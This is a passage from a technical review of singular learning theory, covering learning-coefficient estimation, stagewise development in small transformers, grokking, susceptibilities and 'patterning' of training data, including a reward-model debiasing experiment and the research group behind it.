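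Lakkapragada also estimated the LLC of polynomials of degree up to 1,000, fitted to 500 data points, and again got values below the theoretical ones. A likely cause is that many coefficients hardly affect the loss. Between −½ and ½ the mean square of x¹⁰ is about 5 × 10⁻⁸, and nβ is about 80, so with γ = 1 the coefficient of x¹⁰ adds almost nothing to the estimate. Beyond degree 499, 500 points also cannot determine all the coefficients. Lakkapragada instead argues that restricting the inputs to a short interval makes the model singular, but it cannot, because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval.

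### From the theorem to a trained network

Even with a perfect estimate, Watanabe's theorems would not directly apply to ordinary training, which does not sample from a posterior. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows the gradient on successive batches of data and then stops. The LLC can still be defined and estimated at the trained weights w*, because the volume around w* is the same however training reached them, and the Langevin sampler adds its own noise. But nobody has proved that SGD favours weights with a low LLC. For a Bayesian posterior, this preference follows from the free energy, in which a lower λ can make up for a higher loss. Lau and colleagues suspect that something similar holds for SGD. When they trained an 18-layer image classifier with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, its estimated LLC was lower and its test accuracy higher. This is a correlation,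 and nobody knows the true LLCs of these networks.

The trained weights may also not be at a minimum, particularly if they come from the middle of training. If the loss has a constant slope g in some direction, the sampler drifts downhill and that direction adds −(nβg)²/γ to the estimate. This can make the estimate negative, which is impossible for a volume exponent. A stronger pull toward the trained weights reduces the drift, but Lau and colleagues warn that too strong a pull leaves the loss with too little influence on the sampler. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) treats the estimate as an approximation to the true LLC only near a local minimum of the loss used for sampling. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a different measure of volume, meant to work far from any minimum and without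 what it calls an "ad-hoc localizing term".

That Gaussian term is hard to justify theoretically, because the free energy theorem concerns a bounded region and a Gaussian is positive everywhere. With γ fixed and enough data, the posterior would move from w* to any distant weights with a lower loss. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the term gives the correct LLC under suitable conditions on γ, but they have not found those conditions. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the practical aim as choosing γ so that the samples cover the minimum without reaching neighbouring minima.

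In the two-weight network with n = 1,000,000, the exact calculation gives estimates of 0.42, 0.38 and 0.25 for γ = 1, 10 and 100. Estimates for real networks depend on γ in a similar way. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that the estimate for one trained model varied linearly with the logarithm of γ at several step sizes. It describes this as consistent with theory, because a weaker pull lets the sampler reach more volume. But the LLC is a property of the loss near w* and does not depend on γ, so such a trend means that the choice of γ partly determines the estimate.

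Something other than the pull often keeps the samples near w*. For their largest networks, Lau and colleagues used γ = 1, a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 50,000 steps. The samples stay nearby because the run is short, and the pull would close only about 0.05% of any distance from w* in that time. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the question of what confines the sampler a central open problem. Existing convergence proofs don't answer it because they assume that the gradient grows at most in proportion to distance, and it grows faster in a deep linear network with two or more layers.

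Without a proof, researchers rely on diagnostics. Lau and colleagues recommend choosing a step size at which numerical errors are rare and running the sampler until the loss levels off, because stopping early gives too low a value. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) varies the step size, nβ and γ until the sampling looks satisfactory at every selected stage of training, and leaves the robustness of this procedure to future work.

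The temperature used in practice can also depart from the theorem, which requires nβ to grow without limit. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) uses nβ = 1.77 in one set of experiments, although n/log n is at least 2.72 for every sample size above one. These experiments also average over all the sampler's steps, including the early ones that Lau and colleagues advise discarding. The results may still be useful for comparing parts of a network under matched settings, but they are not estimates of a volume exponent in Watanabe's limit.

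A more basic objection is that real datasets may be far too small for that limit. Suppose the true map in the 2 × 2 example is invertible, but its effect on the output is only about 0.01 times the noise. Its learning coefficient is 2, but with far fewer than 10,000 observations one can't distinguish the map from zero, and 3/2 describes the learning better. The online essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that large networks are full of such near-zeros. The singular values of a trained weight matrix typically fall off gradually, so no sample size separates the zeros from the rest. The essay argues that the singular approximation then gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong.

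The essay recommends reinterpreting the measurements rather than rejecting them. It suggests reading λ̂ as physicists read a heat capacity, as the response of the average loss to temperature, which is well defined whether or not a singularity explains it. This seems the safer reading for large networks, but it doesn't guarantee that λ̂ equals the coefficient in the free energy theorem, and therefore doesn't guarantee that the λ/n law for prediction error applies to λ̂.

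### Does λ explain generalisation?

That law had encouraged the larger hope that SLT explains why networks with more weights than data points still predict well on new data. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued that it does not. λ measures how precisely one must set a particular model's parameters to represent a function. This need not match any ordinary idea of how simple the function is, and a model can satisfy all of Watanabe's assumptions and still favour absurd functions.

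Lau and colleagues accept this point and give a one-parameter example of their own,

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), with w between 0 and 1,

where f₁ is the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 1 the distance from f₁ is proportional to 1 − w, so K is quadratic and f₁ has λ = ½. Near w = 0 the distance from f₂ is proportional to w⁸, so K grows like w¹⁶ and f₂ has λ = 1/16. Under a uniform prior, 56% of the parameters give the lookup table at least 99% of the weight, and only 0.13% do the same for the identity. A Bayesian with this model starts out strongly biased towards the lookup table.

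Commenters on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* defended the theorem but conceded much of the criticism of its interpretation. One pointed out that λ/n is a real result about generalisation, at least for Bayesian learning with large samples. Another argued that SLT comes close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all, but does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data. Skalse agreed that this gap was exactly the criticism.

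A further reply tried to narrow it by arguing that if a small network generated the data, a larger one has spare units, which give it more ways to represent the truth and so lower λ. This holds in Kurumadani's setting, where the network with four tanh units has λ ≤ 1 when the true function is zero and λ = 4 when the function needs all four units. Skalse answered that this helps only if small networks describe the world well, which is an assumption about the world and not a theorem of SLT. The answer seems right, but the assumption is plausible, and Skalse also expects low λ to go with simplicity in real neural networks. Both sides thought the theory was more promising for explaining abrupt changes during training.

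## What researchers have found about training

Developmental interpretability is the study of a network's internal structure through how it forms during training. Its main hypothesis is that training passes through stages, with the network reaching a lower loss but a higher local learning coefficient (LLC), λ, at each one. The idea comes from applying the free energy formula separately to the neighbourhood of each solution. Apart from smaller terms, the posterior favours the solution with the lowest nL + λ log n, where L is the solution's loss and n is the number of training examples.

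If a simple solution has λ = 20 and a complex one has λ = 30 but a loss lower by 0.01, the lower loss contributes 0.01n in favour of the complex solution and the higher λ contributes 10 log n against it. With 1,000 observations these terms are 10 and 69, so the posterior favours the simple solution. With 20,000 they are 200 and 99, so it favours the complex one. The terms are equal at about n = 9,118, and the posterior shifts abruptly around that point. The odds are about 100 to 1 for the simple solution at n = 8,600 and about 100 to 1 against it at n = 9,630.

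In this example the preferred solution changes as the amount of data grows, whereas a network in training changes with each gradient step. Murfet, who directed research at Timaeus, treats the first as a phase transition in the physicist's sense and the second as a matter for the theory of dynamical systems. Murfet grants that the link between them is "not obvious" but argues that SLT provides one, because critical points of the loss, where its gradient is zero, dominate both the phases of the posterior and the path of training. This argument makes the hypothesis reasonable, but the hypothesis does not follow from Watanabe's theorem.

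### Stages in small transformers

In the best-known test, from 2024, Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and 3 million parameters for 50,000 steps on a large collection of text. They estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training and drew stage boundaries where its curve levelled off. This gave five stages, the first four ending at about steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000. Separate tests of the model's behaviour were consistent with these boundaries. The model learned which tokens tend to follow which, then longer common phrases, and then, over the third and fourth stages, the two halves of an induction circuit. This circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it, so after "the cat … the" it predicts "cat".

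The loss and the estimate did not trade off at every stage. The estimate dipped in the third stage, and in another transformer, which solved linear regression problems from examples in its input, it fell during two of five stages while the loss also fell slightly. The free energy formula favors a solution with both a lower loss and a lower estimate, but it does not explain why the network would reach that solution late.

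Later that year, George Wang and colleagues refined the LLC in two ways. One version varies only one component, such as an attention head, and the other replaces the training data with a chosen kind, such as code. In the same small transformer, the LLC curves of the sixteen heads fell into groups that matched their functions. The researchers also found a multigram circuit, in which heads in both layers together predict recurring combinations of tokens that may be separated by other tokens.

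These two papers used the local posterior to take measurements, and the free energy formula served only as motivation. Timaeus, looking back on 2024, wrote that its papers had verified key predictions of SLT, which is too strong a claim for these two.

A common objection is that "phase transition" in machine learning often means only an S-shaped loss curve. The two-weight network y = abx produces one without any Bayesian statistics. Let the true output be x, so that the loss is ½(1 − ab)², and start both weights at the same small value. Under continuous gradient descent the product s = ab obeys

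ds/dt = 2s(1 − s),

whose solution is the S-shaped logistic curve. From s = 0.001, the product takes 2.4 units of time to reach 0.1 and another 2.2 to reach 0.9. From s = 0.000001 the initial wait is 5.8, and the rise still takes 2.2. The plateau does lie near a critical point, a = b = 0, which suits Murfet's account. But its length depends on the starting weights, while the switch in the posterior depends on n.

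The evidence would be stronger if another quantity changed at the same step, as the heads did in the 2024 study, or if an intervention moved the transition in a predicted direction. The most direct test would be to vary the size of the dataset and check whether the preferred solution changes at the size implied by L and λ.

### Grokking

Sometimes a network fits its training data early, generalises badly for a long time, and then suddenly generalises well. This is grokking, and in it λ should fall at nearly constant training loss. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* studies it in networks that learn addition modulo a prime p, with K hidden units that each square a weighted sum of the inputs. Each unit has 3p weights. Near a typical true solution, and if K is not too large,

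λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

Each unit has one fewer effective parameter than it has weights, because multiplying its input weights by c and dividing its output weights by c² leaves the network's output unchanged. With p = 97 and K = 100 units, the learning coefficient λ is 14,500, slightly less than half the parameter count, which is 14,550. The proof uses algebraic geometry to show that λ is half the dimension of a secant variety, the set of all sums of K one-unit functions.

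The paper also derives values of λ for memorising and generalising solutions, and it describes grokking as a move from a higher λ to a lower one. In its experiments, the estimated LLC followed the onset of generalisation. The paper uses Watanabe's theorem to rank the two solutions, but not to explain the delay before generalisation, since the dataset stays fixed throughout. If both solutions fit the data equally well and their λ differ by 10, the leading terms put the posterior odds at n¹⁰ to 1 for the generalising one from the start, so whatever holds the network at the memorising solution must come from the optimiser.

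### Susceptibilities and patterning

An intervention needs some way to tell which data affect which part of a network. Baker and colleagues proposed susceptibilities for this purpose in 2025. Let φ(w) be any quantity that depends on the weights, for example the loss when only one attention head may vary. Mix a small fraction h of new data into the training distribution, and let ΔL(w) be the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. The susceptibility is the rate at which the posterior average of φ responds, divided by nβ:

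χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL), at h = 0.

The covariance appears because the mixture multiplies the posterior density by e^(−nβhΔL), which shifts weight towards parameters that fit the new data well. Samples from the original posterior are therefore enough to predict the response.

A model with one weight illustrates the identity. Let the old loss be ½w² and the new one ½(w − 1)², with a flat prior and φ = w. The posterior has mean 0 and variance 1/(nβ), and ΔL = ½ − w, so χ = 1/(nβ) and the predicted mean after the change is h. This matches the minimum of the mixed loss, which is at w = h. This model is regular, but the identity also holds for singular models. Susceptibilities require a local posterior but not Watanabe's theorem.

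Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run the calculation backwards. Put the susceptibilities in a matrix χ with a row for each observable φ and a column for each training example. Apart from a constant factor, a small reweighting dh of the examples changes the observables by dμ = χ dh. Patterning starts from the desired change and solves for the data:

dh = χ† dμ,

where χ† is the pseudo-inverse, which picks the smallest reweighting that achieves the change or comes closest to it. If one observable has susceptibilities 3 and 4 to two examples, the smallest reweighting that raises it by 1 is (0.12, 0.16).

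They first targeted the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter transformer. They found the tokens most strongly coupled to the circuit, multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four new models at each setting. At 0, the induction heads almost never formed. At 2 and 4 they formed sooner, and the models at 4 often had three induction heads, while the unmodified models typically had one. The direction of the effect is unsurprising, because most of these tokens complete repeated phrases, and a model that never learns from repeated phrases gets little training signal to form a circuit for them. The experiment does support the conclusion that the susceptibilities identified the right tokens.

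In a harder experiment, networks classified strings of brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data left out every incorrectly nested string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore reach zero loss either by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets, and the free energy formula favours whichever solution has the lower λ. Wang and Murfet looked for examples that would raise the LLC of one solution more than the other, added similar strings to the data, and trained 100 networks on each version. Accuracy on the omitted strings is near 1 for networks that check nesting and near 0 for those that count.

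| Training data | Intended effect | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| Added "almost nested" strings | Favour counting | 0.004 |
| Added "almost equal" strings | Favour nesting | 0.497 |

Both shifts went in the intended direction, but only one happened for the intended reason. The "almost equal" strings were meant to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but the LLC fell for both solutions, and by more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation to be accurate.

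This experiment relies on Watanabe's formula more than the others do, and it also shows the formula's limits. A difference of 1 in λ would make the posterior odds roughly n to 1, yet the original data produced networks of both kinds. Either the two coefficients are nearly equal or SGD does not reach solutions in the posterior's proportions. Wang and Murfet describe the match between SGD and the posterior as a hypothesis and offer their results as evidence for it.

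*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* tested another prediction by retraining. A 15-million-parameter transformer learned to generate 16 × 16 grids in which occupied cells connect the bottom to the top. The susceptibilities implied that models would learn this connectedness better from sparser grids, and models trained on a sparser mixture learned it faster. The method again uses only the local posterior.

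### Debiasing a reward model

Patterning's first practical use came in September 2026. Reward models score a chatbot's responses, and developers train the chatbot to score highly. These models tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, on 74,508 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They measured its bias toward style with the RM-Bench benchmark. The wrong answer has the richer style in the benchmark's Hard comparisons, and the right answer has it in the Easy ones.

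Their observables were the losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons, and their target was a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on the other two. They used the pseudo-inverse to convert this target into one weight per training pair. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected responses. A finer target used fifteen losses, covering each kind of question separately. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

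| Test | Original data | Three-loss target | Fifteen-loss target |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |
| Safe requests the model should answer, Easy | 96.3 | 52.2 | 94.6 |

With the three-loss target, the gain on Hard almost equals the loss on Easy. The model relies less on style, and its accuracy when the styles match is slightly lower. The gain is uneven across domains, with Hard accuracy rising from 29.9% to 65.9% on chat but barely changing on code. The closest competing method, SteerRM, suppresses formatting features inside a finished reward model and needs no retraining. Its best gains on Hard were 10.3 points in its main setup and 13.2 when it took the features from RM-Bench itself, but it was tested on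 different reward models, so the results are not directly comparable. A simpler baseline that reweighted the pairs by length alone overcorrected, leaving Hard accuracy above Easy accuracy, and its RewardBench 2 score fell much more.

The collapse in the table's last row was the worst side effect. Wang and colleagues traced much of it to 2,112 pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. The method had treated these as examples of length bias and reduced their weight. Resetting those weights to 1 and retraining cut the drop from 44.1 points to 13.3 without reducing the gain on Hard. The weights also raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on the 2B version of Gemma 2 and 13.6 points on the 27B version, but by only 2.8 points on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

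Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is an independent test. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end GPUs. SLT's contribution is a proof that the estimated susceptibilities converge to the true ones as nβ grows and β shrinks. The experiment used nβ = 300 and a reweighting far too large for the linear approximation. The researchers say that the theory supplies a direction for the change, and that the usefulness of this direction at such a strong reweighting is an empirical finding.

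### Evidence from a billion-parameter model

If λ measures how tightly the data constrain a component, the components that matter most to a computation should have the highest values. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026) tested this by studying how Pythia-1B, a language model with 154 public training checkpoints, closes nested brackets. It first identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 components by intervention alone. Removing the part of these components' output that tracks open brackets cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left it at about 60%.

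At the final checkpoint, LLC estimates and the effects of deleting each component ranked the 144 components similarly, with a correlation of 0.64. On natural text containing brackets, the correlation fell to 0.16. During training, changes in a component's total curvature tracked changes in its deletion effect, with a median correlation of 0.51 after controls for loss, weight size and training step. But pairing each component's curvature with the median deletion effect of all components gave nearly the same correlation, 0.50, so most of the agreement reflects a trend across the whole model and is weak evidence about any one component. A more specific measure, the sensitivity of the predictions to scaling a component's output, reached a correlation of 0.97, and total curvature added almost nothing once the analysis included it.

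The study also separated ordinary curvature from the higher-order terms that distinguish SLT from classical theory. Within the region where the model's predictions stay nearly unchanged, fourth-order terms made up a median of 0.032% of the estimate at one representative setting. The count of constrained directions kept rising as the temperature fell, without converging. So although the study uses the term "learning coefficient", it measured almost entirely the Fisher matrix in Pythia, and its results do not depend on Watanabe's theorem for singular models.

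### When training continues

Susceptibilities describe an average over weights sampled around a checkpoint. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, points out that this average need not match what the network does when training continues, and that the method doesn't measure how much the response varies between repeated continuations. Truong measured that variation for a different intervention, tripling the weight decay for 200 steps in small transformers learning modular addition. The effect on test loss 500 steps after the increase began was highly repeatable, with a reliability of 0.93.

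Fifteen measurements of each checkpoint's weights, activations and gradients helped predict this effect within a training run, but were much less useful for finding checkpoints in different runs that would respond alike. They seemed to improve the matching by 16.1%, but shuffled measurements did at least as well in 30% of placebo tests. The experiment shows that measurements can be less useful across runs than within one, but it doesn't show that this is true of susceptibilities, because none of the fifteen was a susceptibility.

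The patterning studies partly answer the objection, because the researchers retrained networks and observed the result. But a version of the objection still applies. The researchers derived the reward-model weights from samples around a finished model, then applied them from the first step of a new run. Linear response theory describes how the posterior near the finished model would shift, but it does not explain why a run that starts elsewhere should end up where the calculation predicts.

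### Timaeus and Resolution

Much of this research comes from one small group. Timaeus launched in late October 2023, and its early priority was to support work on SLT and developmental interpretability (Hoogland 2024, *Timaeus's First Four Months*). In June 2026, Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi of Timaeus helped found Resolution, a larger nonprofit for AI alignment research, with Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It launched as Sequent but changed its name two weeks later because a startup was already called Sequent. According to Irving, the new name refers partly to resolution of singularities.

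Other Timaeus researchers also joined Resolution, and the research programme has moved with them. Wang and Murfet published *Patterning* from Timaeus in January and the reward-model study from Resolution in September. Coefficient Giving has granted Resolution $160 million, of which $108 million is a base amount and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs.

The founders do not expect SLT to solve alignment alone. They suggest in their launch post that it "might give us the knobs" (when to intervene in training) but not the settings (what behaviour to aim for). Similarly, in the reward-model experiment, susceptibilities determined which pairs to reweight, but people decided that style should count for less and tried several targets before settling on one. To decide what behaviour to aim for, Resolution looks to scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI systems as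 they become more capable than the people checking them.
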